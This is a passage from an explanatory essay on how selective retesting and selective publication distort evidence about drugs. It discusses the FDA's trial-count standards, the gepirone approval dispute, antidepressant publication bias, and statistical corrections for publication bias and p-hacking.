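Seeing every result doesn't help, though, if the agency counts only the passes. For decades the FDA's usual standard was two successful trials, and neither the law nor the agency's guidance limited the number of failed trials.

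### Two passes out of ten

Suppose a sponsor runs ten trials of one drug and two pass. As before, 10% of drugs work and a working drug passes 80% of the time. The table gives the chance that this drug works with the 5% false-pass rate of the running example and with the 2.5% that the FDA normally allows.

| What the evaluator takes into account | 5% false passes | 2.5% false passes |
|---|---|---|
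| Two passes, as if there had been no other trials | 97% | 99% |
| At least two passes in ten trials, other results unknown | 56% | 82% |
| Two passes and eight failures | 0.01% | 0.04% |

For the first row, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds by 16 twice. For the second, the evaluator needs the chance that a drug passes at least two of ten trials. A working drug almost always does, and a useless one does 8.6% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.086, or about 11.6. In the third row, each of the eight failures multiplies the odds by 0.21, and together they far outweigh the two passes.

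An agency that approves every drug with two or more passes has the information for the third row, but its decisions are only as good as the second row's because it treats a drug with eight passes and a drug with two as equally proven. Of the drugs it approves from sponsors with ten trials each, 56% work. The agency could easily spot most of its mistakes, since a working drug averages eight passes in ten trials, while 87% of the useless drugs that qualify have exactly two.

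Full disclosure therefore removes the problem of hidden retesting only if the evaluator's rule takes failed trials into account. If the rule ignores them, a sponsor gains as much from an extra trial as it would if it could hide the result.

### How many trials the FDA requires

US law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness since 1962. The FDA took this to mean at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own. Congress made clear in 1997 that the agency could accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, but two remained the standard. In February 2026, senior FDA officials Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary announced that one trial would be enough (Beaney, 2026, *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval*).

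The FDA gave the details in June, in its draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Two law firms, Arnold & Porter in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) and Latham & Watkins in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), read the draft as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader (December 3, 2026), treats the one-trial standard as current. Sponsors may still run two trials, and the FDA may recommend a second, for example when the first left out many of the people who would take the drug.

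Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 on, the most common number of studies behind an approval was already one.

Uncounted failures are more dangerous when fewer passes are required. The next table assumes that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial and that the agency checks only whether the sponsor has enough passes.

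| Most trials the sponsor will run | Chance an approved drug works, one pass required | Chance an approved drug works, two passes required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | – |
| 2 | 68% | 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 48% | 95% |
| 10 | 33% | 82% |
| 20 | 22% | 56% |

A sponsor needs to run many trials before a rule requiring two passes starts to fail badly, but a second attempt already noticeably weakens a rule requiring one. The real standard is stricter than the middle column because the FDA also wants confirmatory evidence, and if that evidence is weak, it wants more than a bare pass from the trial. Still, the agency has more reason than before to ask about every other trial of the drug.

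In the June draft, the FDA says that all relevant trials should be considered and that sponsors should submit conflicting evidence along with supportive evidence. A good trial that finds no effect, and is precise enough to rule out a meaningful one, could call the successful trials into question unless there is a compelling explanation. The agency doesn't say how many failures are too many. That may be sensible, since a large trial that rules out a benefit is much stronger evidence against a drug than a small inconclusive one, though both count as failures.

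The draft also applies the reasoning behind the 64% in the running example. The FDA warns that the usual 2.5% limit may not be strict enough for a single trial if the prior is low, perhaps because nobody understands the disease well. With a prior of 1%, a drug that passes one trial at that limit has only a 24% chance of working.

Confirmatory evidence can itself be selective. In some circumstances, the FDA would accept trials showing that other approved drugs in the same class work, but Senn's example of related compounds shows that the failures in a class matter too. If five similar drugs reached late trials and two won approval, an evaluator who looks only at those two will be too optimistic about a sixth.

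### A simulation of the two-trial rule and Senn's reply

In 2017 Don van Ravenzwaaij and John Ioannidis published a simulation study of the FDA's two-trial rule. Senn describes their method in *Automatic for the people?*. The simulated drugs had no effect, a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) or a medium one (0.5). Each sponsor ran 2, 3, 4, 5 or 20 trials, with between 20 and 1,000 patients per group. For each of the 75 combinations, the simulation ran until it had produced 500 cases with exactly two significant trials. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis then calculated a Bayes factor for each case and used it to judge the rule. The medical blogger Richard Lehman summed up their message as "Bayes factors consistently quantify strength of evidence, p is valueless."

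Senn calls the approach a "hopeless mishmash" of frequentist and Bayesian methods. The simulation fixes the truth about each drug, as a frequentist would, but keeps only the cases with two significant trials. The rule approves the drug in all of those cases, so it is right whenever the simulated drug works and wrong whenever it doesn't, whatever the Bayes factors are. One would also have to count the drugs that never reached two significant trials to find out how good the rule is.

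Senn also objects to treating a Bayes factor as a neutral standard, because it depends on which effects the analyst thinks possible if the drug works. Take a trial with 527 patients per group, enough for 90% power against an effect of 0.2. A barely significant result corresponds to a measured effect of 0.12, which supports any true effect between 0 and 0.24 over zero effect, but supports zero effect over any effect larger than 0.24. The same result therefore counts in the drug's favour if the analyst expects modest effects, and against it if the analyst expects only large ones. Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis used a standard wide prior. Senn doubts that it suits drugs that have already passed laboratory screening and several rounds of human trials, and says they should have checked it against the results of late trials.

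The two-of-ten calculation avoids the first objection because it starts from an explicit share of drugs that work and compares how often working and useless drugs reach two passes, counting the drugs that fall short. The second objection still applies, since somebody has to supply the 10% and the 80%.

Senn also objects to the premise. He thinks the FDA might accept two significant trials out of three, but finds it "frankly incredible" that it would accept two out of twenty without further supporting evidence, and asks whether anyone knows of such a case. Commenters on his post disagreed. Stan Young, who had worked in industry, had heard "on some authority" that the total number of trials could be anything, though he doubted that many companies would pay for a large number. Keith O'Rourke, who had worked for a similar agency, said that even one non-significant trial in three would cause serious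 alarm.

Senn's criticism of the simulation seems right, but he has his own doubts about the rule. If two identical trials barely pass, each with a result 1.96 standard errors above zero, their combined score is 2.77. A useless drug passes both trials once in 1,600 attempts. A single test of the pooled data with that error rate would require a score of about 3.23. (Senn gives 3.02, which matches a rate of one in 800.) Two narrow passes are therefore weaker evidence than the rule's error rate suggests.

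### Gepirone: two passes and a long list of failures

The FDA approved the antidepressant gepirone in 2023, and its record is closer to two successes in twenty trials than to two in three. The review is unusually well documented because officials disagreed about it for years. In a history prepared for a meeting of outside advisers, the FDA (2015) reported that three successive companies had run 12 short-term trials and one relapse-prevention trial of the extended-release tablets. Two of the short-term trials passed.

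Access to the full record let the FDA catch two problems that an outside reader would have had little chance of catching. The first application, in 1999, relied on a two-centre trial that had not passed overall. The sponsor had analysed the centres separately and submitted one of them as a positive trial. The FDA refused to file the application. Later, the sponsor removed 40 patients from the analysis of the relapse trial, several years after the treatment assignments were known, and reported the trial as a success. The FDA did not accept that analysis either.

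The FDA also had to decide whether an older, fast-acting tablet was the same drug as the new one. At first it told the sponsor that one successful trial of the new tablet would be enough, because a trial of the old one had succeeded. But the old tablet had also failed several trials, and after another failure with the new one, the agency asked for a second successful trial. This was consistent, because if the old tablet's success is evidence about the new one, so are the old tablet's failures.

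The agency rejected gepirone in 2002, 2004 and 2007. By the last rejection the sponsor had its two successful trials, but the review team also counted seven negative short-term trials. A table in the briefing document gives the chance that a useless drug passes exactly two trials: 0.0625% with no failures, about 2% with seven, as in this case, and 2.3% with eight.

That 2% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a working drug would have the same record. If working drugs passed 80% of their trials, they would pass exactly two of nine only 0.03% of the time, and that record would be strong evidence that the drug is useless. But approved antidepressants fail about half their trials, partly because patients on placebo improve so much. A drug that passes half its trials would pass exactly two of nine 7% of the time, which makes the record 3.7 times as likely from a working antidepressant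 as from a useless one. A drug that passes a quarter of its trials would have that record 30% of the time. The record fits a weak drug like this best, but a model in which drugs either work or don't can't represent a weak drug.

#### Failed or negative

Much of the dispute was about four trials that included an approved antidepressant as a comparator. When neither drug beat placebo, the FDA's psychiatry division called the trial "failed" and did not count it against the new drug, reasoning that the trial couldn't have detected an effective drug. When only the comparator beat placebo, the division called the trial "negative" and counted it against the new drug.

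All four were failed trials on the outcomes chosen in advance. The review team reanalysed them with a different depression scale, which most of the other trials had used. On that scale the comparator beat gepirone in three trials and placebo in two, so the team reclassified all four as negative. The sponsor objected that the team was changing the outcome after the fact, an objection that regulators usually make to sponsors.

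Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, settled the matter in 2016 in her *Center Director Decisional Memo*. She would not let reanalyses decide whether a trial had failed. But she also disliked ignoring failed trials, because when a comparator fails to beat placebo half the time, its result is weak evidence of whether a particular trial was sound. She also noted that the rule worked in only one direction, because the division still counted a trial as a pass if the new drug beat placebo and the comparator didn't.

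Her memo contains enough data to estimate how strongly a failed or negative trial counts against a drug. In 46 trials that each tested two approved antidepressants, both drugs beat placebo in 37%, and the two had the same result about 70% of the time. So when one missed, the other missed about 69% of the time, and when one passed, the other missed about 29% of the time. Suppose a useless drug misses 97.5% of the time in either situation. A failed trial, in which the approved drug also misses, then has a likelihood ratio of 0.71, which makes it weak evidence against the tested drug. A negative trial, in which the approved drug passes, has a ratio of 0.30.

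The table applies these ratios to gepirone, starting from a 10% prior and assuming that a working antidepressant passes half its trials.

| Trials counted | Likelihood ratio | Chance the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| The two passes only | 400 | 98% |
| Also three failures in trials without a comparator | 54 | 86% |
| Also the four disputed trials, as failed | 13 | 60% |
| Also the four disputed trials, as negative | 0.4 | 4% |

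These figures are rough because they leave out the relapse trial and three short-term trials that stopped early, and because one of the four disputed trials also stopped early. But they explain why the officials could not agree. Everyone had the same evidence from the four trials, but changing the label changed the answer from 60% to 4%.

#### The decision

Robert Temple, whose office had rejected the drug, warned that a sponsor could keep running trials until two passed by chance. Woodcock agreed that this could happen, and pointed out that Temple's figure for the chance of a false approval, 0.0625%, assumed only two trials. She also found that the FDA had never said how many negative trials would be too many. It had approved another antidepressant with four positive trials, four negative and one failed.

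Woodcock preferred to combine the effect sizes from all the trials, since counting successes ignores effect size and can classify two nearly identical results differently. None of the combined analyses of the relevant patients suggested that the two successful trials were flukes, though they pointed to a smaller benefit than some other antidepressants have. Gepirone did slightly better than placebo in two of the three negative trials without a comparator drug. The review team had instead stressed that gepirone did worse than placebo in three of the seven trials the team counted as negative.

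The outside advisers had voted 9 to 4 that the failed trials outweighed the successful ones, according to PsychiatryOnline. Woodcock overruled them and called the decision a matter of regulatory judgment, because no standard existed. Her method was better than counting successful trials. Her conclusion that the drug has a modest effect fits the record, but that doesn't settle whether so small an effect justified approval.

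Senn's doubts are partly justified. The FDA did accept gepirone, which had two successful trials and many failures, but only after 17 years and with combined analyses as further support, which he had allowed for. The case was also unusual. The Carlat Report's *Gepirone a First Look* reports that 87% of gepirone's trials were negative, compared with 49% for approved antidepressants in general. A study of psychiatric drugs by Ahn-Horst and colleagues, covered in RAPS's *Study finds variation in evidence for FDA approval*, found only three drugs with more unsuccessful than successful trials.

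Doctors got much less information than the FDA had. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health publication, quotes a review in *JAMA Psychiatry* that counted 2 supportive trials and 11 others, and noted that the final label did not include full information about the approval process. The label describes the two successful trials, so a doctor who relied on it alone would be in the situation shown in the first row of the table, at 98%.

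### Why late trials succeed so often

Companies' late trials pass far more often than their early ones, which might suggest that the companies are hiding failures. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for signs of this in the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They collected 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials. These included phase II trials, which are usually small, and the larger phase III trials that the FDA mostly relies on.

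In company-sponsored trials, 45.7% of phase II results were significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. In trials by universities and government agencies, the share was about 35% in both phases.

An honest process could produce such a jump. Suppose every drug in the running example gets one phase II trial and only those that pass go on to phase III. In phase II, 12.5% pass. Of the drugs that continue, 64% work, so 53% pass phase III. The pass rate more than quadruples even though the sponsors report every result. Economists call this selective continuation. The sponsor responds to a failure by dropping the drug, as in the different-drugs case, and the later passes keep their full value as evidence, provided the evaluator counts the phase II result only once.

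To measure selective continuation, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of phase II trials and checked whether a phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition had followed. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result. Then they weighted each phase II result by that chance, to show what phase III results should look like if the only difference between the phases were that weak drugs had been dropped.

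| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Rise not explained by selective continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 18.4 points |

Dropping weak drugs explains about 85% of the rise for the ten largest companies, and the rest could be chance. For smaller companies, it explains 29%. These companies were more likely to continue after a weak phase II result, presumably because they had fewer other drugs to turn to. Yet their phase III results looked better than one would expect from the results of the large companies, which chose their drugs more carefully.

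The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the significance threshold, which suggests that some results just below it are missing from the registry. But Adda and colleagues found no spike just above the threshold for any group of sponsors. Such spikes are common in academic journals and suggest that researchers have adjusted their results to pass the threshold.

The estimate assumes that a drug would score about as well in phase III as a similar drug did in phase II. This is doubtful for two reasons, which have opposite effects on the estimate. Good phase II results are partly luck and should shrink when the trial is repeated, which would make the unexplained part larger. Phase III trials have more patients, so a real effect should produce a higher score, which would make the unexplained part smaller. Either error seems unlikely to affect small companies so much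 more than large ones, so the contrast between the two groups is more convincing than the exact figures.

These results come from a public registry, and a small company that left a failed trial out of the registry might still have included it in its application to the FDA. The 18.4 points therefore matter mainly to people who have to rely on what sponsors make public.

### Earlier trials as a prior

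A sponsor can also use earlier trials in an application as the prior for a new trial. In its January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the FDA allows this if sponsors justify the prior and guard against favouring the studies with the best results. In the June draft on effectiveness, the FDA adds that sponsors should agree the prior and the criteria for success with the agency when they design the trial.

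The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the January guidance in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, drawing on an article he wrote with Erik van Zwet and Witold Więcek. They welcome the FDA's description of the prior as information from before the study rather than somebody's belief. They also note that the agency still requires a limit on false positives when the prior contains little information, but not when it contains a lot. They think this is reasonable, since a limit calculated for a drug with no effect means little if there is already good evidence of an effect. However, this approach makes it more important that the evidence is complete.

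One reader commented that letting a company choose its own prior is a conflict of interest. Gelman replied that companies already choose other parts of the analysis, and that choosing the prior is acceptable if they have to justify it and the regulator checks the justification. He also discusses other researchers' worry that priors from sponsors would make trials less objective. He answers that every assumption should be open to inspection, including the past data behind the prior, and that readers should be able to compare the result with one that doesn't use the prior.

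In the two-of-ten example, the regulator would have to check which earlier trials went into the prior. With a 2.5% false-pass rate, a sponsor that used only its two successful trials would put the chance that the drug works at 99% before the eleventh trial, and a failure would lower that only to 96%. A sponsor that used all ten would start at 0.04%, and a pass would raise it to about 1%.

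## Judging a published literature with missing results

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files and in the journals

Researchers can sometimes check what the journals left out, because the FDA's public reviews of approved drugs cover trials that never became articles. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the reviews of 12 antidepressants to find 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The companies had told the FDA in advance how they would analyse each trial, so the reviews show whether it passed on the outcome chosen beforehand. Turner and colleagues then looked for an article on each trial and noted which result the article presented first.

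*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) did the same for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| – not published | 1 | 0 |
| Not positive, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
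| – published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect, journal articles | 0.41 | 0.29 |

A doctor who read every article on the older drugs would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. According to the FDA, 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, had succeeded. Eleven trials that the FDA judged not positive were published as positive. In each of them, the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit, and the article presented a better result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles left out the planned result.

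The effects in the table are in standard deviations, so that results from different depression scales can be compared. For the older drugs, the journals' figure was about a third too high. Most of the excess came from leaving out whole trials, which raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.37. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for those that didn't. Changes to the results within published trials account for the rest of the rise, to 0.41. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined every trial, so selection exaggerated a real benefit.

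A reader can't correct for this by taking a quarter off every published effect, because the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalyses the same data, gives the share of unpublished trials for individual drugs. Fluoxetine and controlled-release paroxetine had no unpublished trials, and their published effects were 14% and 11% too high. For sertraline and bupropion, 60% and 67% of the trials were unpublished, and the published effects were 64% and 55% too high.

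Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Companies published nearly half of the non-positive trials as non-positive, up from about a tenth for the older drugs. (The count for the older drugs is 4 of 37 in the later paper and 3 of 36 in the earlier one.) For the two most recent drugs, every trial had an article that agreed with the FDA. Most of the remaining problem came from vilazodone, which had five unpublished trials and a published effect of 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data.

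The two newer trials that the table counts as "published as positive" appeared together in one article on desvenlafaxine. The article pooled them, used a different method for patients who dropped out, and highlighted a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's results for the two trials, they got an effect of 0.10 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.28).

The exaggeration for the newer drugs disappears if the comparison includes only the doses the FDA clearly approved. This offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies have little reason to hide those results. Four drugs are also too few to show that reporting has improved across medicine.

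We can use these counts instead of assuming that a sponsor hides every failure. Suppose a company runs one trial of a drug from the running example, and the result is published at the older antidepressants' rates, so that a pass leads to a favourable article 97% of the time and a failure 31% of the time. A working drug then gets a favourable article 84% of the time and a useless one 34% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 instead of 16, and a drug with a favourable article has a 22% chance of working instead of 64%. At the newer antidepressants' rates, that chance is 34%.

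The company ran only one trial, so the whole drop comes from articles that present a failure as a success, not from missing trials. The calculation is probably too harsh because its rates come from drugs that the FDA approved. A trial of a useless drug may produce fewer good-looking results for an article to put first.

### One treatment or many

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. When all the studies test one treatment, the missing ones measured nearly the same quantity as the published ones, so the situation is close to the same-drug case. Adding more published studies doesn't help, because they were all selected in the same way.

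Suppose journals publish only passes, and results follow the bell curves used earlier, with a threshold of 1.64 standard errors. The published results for a useless drug then average 2.06 standard errors above zero. A reader who combines ten of them in the usual way gets an estimate 6.5 of its own standard errors above zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence. With 100 published results, the average would still be about 2.06, and the reader would be even more confident in it.

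The reader can do better by looking at how large the passing results are. Published results average 2.84 for a working drug and 2.06 for a useless one, with most of the useless drug's results just above the threshold. Ten results are usually enough to tell these averages apart. A correction for selection uses this difference, but it depends on knowing the threshold and on nobody having adjusted the results to get past it.

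A survey of many unrelated treatments is closer to the different-drugs case, where a reader who knows the pool doesn't need to correct for selection, by the lemma of Andrews and Kasy. But readers of a literature usually have to estimate the pool from the same published studies, so selection affects their prior. They need to know how strongly the journals selected to work out that prior, just as a reader studying one treatment needs to know it to correct the combined estimate.

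The antidepressant trials belong to both cases. Each of the older drugs had about six trials, so a doctor interested in sertraline has to worry about missing trials of sertraline. But someone predicting how well a thirteenth antidepressant will work would want the average of 0.31 from the FDA's files, because the journals' average of 0.41 would make the prediction too optimistic.

### Estimating how strongly journals select

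Few fields have an equivalent of the FDA's files, but Andrews and Kasy developed two methods for estimating selection without them. Both estimate how likely an insignificant result is to be published relative to a significant one. Multiplying every publication probability by the same number doesn't change the distribution of published results, so neither method can show how many studies are missing, but the relative probability is enough to correct a published estimate.

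Andrews and Kasy's first method uses replications, in which other researchers repeat a published experiment on new participants. If the two experiments are the same size and results are not selected for publication, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. Suppose there are 100 pairs of each kind, and journals publish insignificant originals a tenth as often as significant ones. Readers will then see 100 pairs in which only the original was significant and ten in which only the replication was. This ten-to-one ratio measures how strongly journals favor significant results. The method works as long as the replicators report their results whatever they find, and Andrews and Kasy extend it to replications of a different size.

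The second method needs only the published estimates and their standard errors, which measure how much chance affects each estimate. Without selection, small studies should find the same effects as large ones, with more scatter. If small studies with weak results are missing, the remaining small studies report larger effects than the large ones do, and the size of that gap shows how strong the selection was.

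This method assumes that the true effect is unrelated to the size of the study. That is doubtful for drug trials, since sponsors usually recruit more patients when they expect a smaller benefit. Small trials would then report larger effects even if every trial were published.

Andrews and Kasy applied the methods to four literatures. The table shows how likely an insignificant result was to appear, as a percentage of the likelihood for a significant one.

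| Literature | Estimates | From replications | From standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | 18 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Psychology experiments | 73 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Minimum wage and employment | about 1,000 | – | about 30% |
| Deworming and children's weight | 22 | – | 250% |

In the two replication projects, significant results were therefore more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The psychology figures are for results that missed even the looser 10% significance level. Results between the 5% and 10% levels were about a fifth as likely to be published as significant ones.

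The factor of 30 for economics combines the journals' selection with the replicators' own, because the replicators picked the most important significant finding from each article. It is also imprecise, since there were only 18 experiments, and a factor of 12 would fit the data too. Still, the two methods agree fairly well in both fields, which is some support for the second one.

If journals selected this strongly among repeated tests of one drug, readers would have to discount a published pass heavily. Suppose a sponsor in the running example retests a drug until a result is published, and a failure is one-thirtieth as likely to be published as a pass. After a published pass, the chance that the drug works would be 15%.

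For a measured effect, the correction depends on how far the result is from the threshold. Andrews and Kasy use an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, whatever the true effect is. In their example, journals publish all results more than 1.96 standard errors from zero and a tenth of the rest. Solving their equation for this example reduces a published result of 2 standard errors to about 0.7 and one of 3 to about 2.8, and barely changes one of 4. They advise readers to take very weak and very strong results roughly at face value and to be most suspicious of those that just pass.

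Correcting for the estimated selection removes much of the apparent evidence. Among the 18 economics experiments, the number with 95% intervals that excluded zero fell from 16 to 6. Among the 73 psychology studies, it fell from 62 to 28. The corrected estimates were fairly close to the replication results, though less so for the psychology studies with the strongest original results.

The minimum-wage studies show what selection does to an average. Results that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Correcting for this cut the average estimated effect on employment by more than half, from 0.041 to 0.018. (The figures are elasticities, so 0.018 means that a 10% rise in the minimum wage lowers employment by about 0.18%.)

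The deworming figure shows how hard it is to estimate selection from a small literature. Taken literally, the figure of 250% means that insignificant results were two and a half times as likely to be published as significant ones. Andrews and Kasy got 25% when they fitted the same data by another method, and both estimates were too imprecise to show whether there was any selection at all. The data consisted of 22 estimates from 20 trials, which is more than a reader will find for most drugs.

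### Averaging over several corrections

Readers can correct for missing results in several ways, and the answer can depend on which they choose. Some methods, such as Andrews and Kasy's, model the chance of publication directly. Others fit a line relating the estimates to their standard errors, then extend it to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Andrews and Kasy point out that this line can mislead when results are published selectively, because the true relationship is curved.

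František Bartoš and colleagues proposed in 2023 that analysts should use the different corrections together. Their method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, treats each combination of assumptions as a separate model. Some models include a real effect and some don't, and some include selection of one form or another. Each model's weight depends on how well it predicted the published data:

weight of a model ∝ prior probability of the model × probability of the data under the model

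The final estimate is the weighted average of the models' estimates. Suppose a model without selection gives an effect of 0.45, a model with strong selection gives 0.05, and the analyst considers them equally plausible before seeing the data. If the data are nine times as probable under the second model, that model gets 90% of the weight and the final estimate is 0.09. An evaluator who doesn't know a sponsor's test budget averages over the possible budgets in the same way.

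The method has been applied to a large body of research on nudges, which are changes to how people encounter a choice, such as making the healthy option the default. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) summarises the dispute over how well nudges work. In a meta-analysis of 455 estimates from 334 studies, Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with model averaging and put the average between 0.04 and 0.11. Their Bayes factor was below 1, so the data did not favour an average effect over none.

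The studies tested many different interventions, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Someone judging a new nudge should use that average as part of the prior. Averaging across models protects the reader only against errors that some of the models avoid. If all of them wrongly assume that researchers reported their results honestly and journals then selected which ones to publish, the combined estimate will reflect the same error.

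### When manipulation makes the average less biased

Cai and colleagues model how a researcher might respond to knowing that journals prefer significant estimates. After getting an estimate, the researcher can retest, which here means repeating the whole experiment, or make small changes to the analysis, such as dropping an outlier or moving a cut-off, until the result just reaches significance. Both have drawbacks for the researcher. Cai and colleagues then compare the average published estimate with what it would be if journals still preferred significant results but researchers did neither.

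Retesting never reduces the bias in this model. If journals only slightly prefer strong results, researchers don't find retesting worthwhile, and the bias stays the same. If the preference is strong enough to make them retest, the average published estimate moves further from the truth, because researchers now hide weak results that a journal might have published. This extra bias shrinks towards zero as journals get closer to rejecting all weak results, since they would have rejected the hidden ones anyway.

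Small manipulations can raise or lower the average published result. They turn insignificant results into significant ones, which raises the average by removing low numbers from it. But the manipulated results land barely past the threshold, so they lower the average among significant results. When journals publish almost nothing insignificant, there are few low numbers to remove, so the published average falls overall.

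The running example shows why an evaluator should not welcome this. Suppose journals publish only results of 1.64 or higher, and researchers who get a result between 1 and 1.64 raise it to exactly 1.64. The average published result for a useless drug falls from 2.06 to 1.77, closer to the true value of zero. But the share of useless drugs that pass rises from 5% to 16%, and the chance that a drug with a published pass works falls from 64% to 39%.

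Retesting similarly does harm that the average published result doesn't show. If journals reject every failure, giving a useless drug ten attempts to pass leaves its average published result at 2.06 but raises its chance of getting published from 5% to 40%. Cai and colleagues stress that they study only the bias of published estimates, and that manipulation still produces more false positives. An evaluator who wants to know whether a drug works should care at least as much about false positives as about that bias.

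Cai and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the research on nudges and to studies of whether development aid raises economic growth. The effects on growth are partial correlations, so the two columns are not comparable.

| | Nudges | Development aid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publication for other results, relative to positive significant ones | 8% | 15% |
| Estimated true average | 0.17 | −0.11 |
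| Expected published average with selection by journals only | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Actual published average | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Effect of researchers' behaviour on the bias | 54% smaller | 27% larger |

For nudges, selection by journals alone would have produced a bias of 0.79, and the actual bias was 0.36. The published nudge results cluster just above the significance threshold, as expected if researchers had made small adjustments. The aid studies have no such cluster. Other economists have argued that aid researchers searched through sets of control variables for a positive result, a practice that may more closely resemble retesting.

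The percentages are less certain than the difference between the two fields. Nobody can observe what journals would have published if researchers had not responded, so the third row of the table comes entirely from the model. Cai and colleagues assume that true effects follow a bell curve, that they are unrelated to study size, and that researchers repeat an experiment at most once. They also use only the most significant estimate from each nudge study and each aid paper. Changing the limit on repeats or the choice of estimate made little difference, but the estimates of the true averages are imprecise, and neither is clearly different from zero.

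The estimate of 0.17 for nudges is higher than the 0.04 to 0.11 from model averaging, but the two results are compatible given the uncertainty. Both are far below the original 0.45.

### What published results can't reveal

Before correcting for selection, a reader can check for it with a funnel plot, a common tool that shows each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot looks lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of the published trials for each of the 12 older drugs, and none looks lopsided, although 22 trials that were not positive were never published. One likely reason is that the missing trials were not especially small, with a median of 146 patients, compared with 153 for the published trials.

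Other tests use the distribution of p-values or test statistics across a literature. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, studied how often such tests detect selective reporting by researchers. The tests work better if researchers stop at the first significant result, because this creates a sudden jump in the distribution at the significance threshold. If researchers instead try several analyses and report the smallest p-value, the whole distribution shifts smoothly and most of the tests are unlikely to detect it. Selective publication by journals makes detection easier, but the tests then can't show whether the journals or the researchers were responsible.

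Some selection is impossible to detect from published statistics, however many there are. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, a paper first posted in 2025, proves this by constructing pairs of literatures, one honest and one selective, that look identical. An honest test statistic is the true effect plus random noise. Suppose that true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each researcher measures an effect twice and reports the larger result. The published statistic is then

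one bell-curve variable + the larger of two others

In the selective literature, the first term is the true effect and the second is noise. An honest literature would produce exactly the same distribution if the two terms swapped roles. The average true effect would then be 0.56 standard errors instead of zero (if the two measurements have independent errors), and a reader could not tell from the published results whether the literature was selective or honest.

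Faridani's other examples are just as hard to spot. In one, researchers report their estimates honestly but pick a standard error half the correct size. Treatments with no effect then appear significant 33% of the time instead of 5%, and the literature looks like an honest one with many large effects. In another, an editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance that the true effect is positive. The published record looks as if every effect were positive, though a third of them are negative. In a version where the editor also considers the standard errors, knowing them doesn't help, so Andrews and Kasy's second method, which assumes that publication depends only on how significant the result is, could miss the selection entirely.

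Retesting until a result passes a fixed threshold is different, because it always leaves a jump that a large enough sample will reveal. But the sample may have to be very large, whatever test is used. If true effects vary, a small amount of selective reporting looks almost the same as a slightly different mix of true effects. Faridani shows that when the share of selective researchers is around 1/√n, where n is the number of published results, no valid test can do better than chance.

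Faridani devised a test that finds any detectable selection if the sample is large enough. It measures how far the published distribution is from the nearest one that honest reporting could have produced. The test found distortions in all four types of study examined in a sample of 19,155 test statistics from leading economics journals. Neither this test nor the older ones found any in 17,680 statistics from 5,310 large medical trials in Cochrane reviews, a widely used collection of systematic reviews.

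The medical result is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't rule out selection in the trials of any particular drug. The test combines thousands of trials of different treatments, and Faridani warns that when true effects vary, failing to find selection is only weak evidence that there was none. The antidepressant trials show how much selection there can be in a class of drugs even when the published results pass a visual check.

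Evidence from outside the journals avoids these limits. Replications help because nobody selected them for their results, and regulators' files help because they include the failures. Even a bare list of trials is useful. Of the 23 unpublished trials of older antidepressants, 22 were not positive. At those rates, an unpublished trial in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which is almost as damaging as the 0.21 for a failure that the sponsor admits. An evaluator who has read one favourable article gives the drug a 22% chance of working. Learning of a second, unpublished trial lowers that chance to 6%, which is below where it stood before the evaluator read anything.

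## Setting an approval threshold when the sponsor can retest

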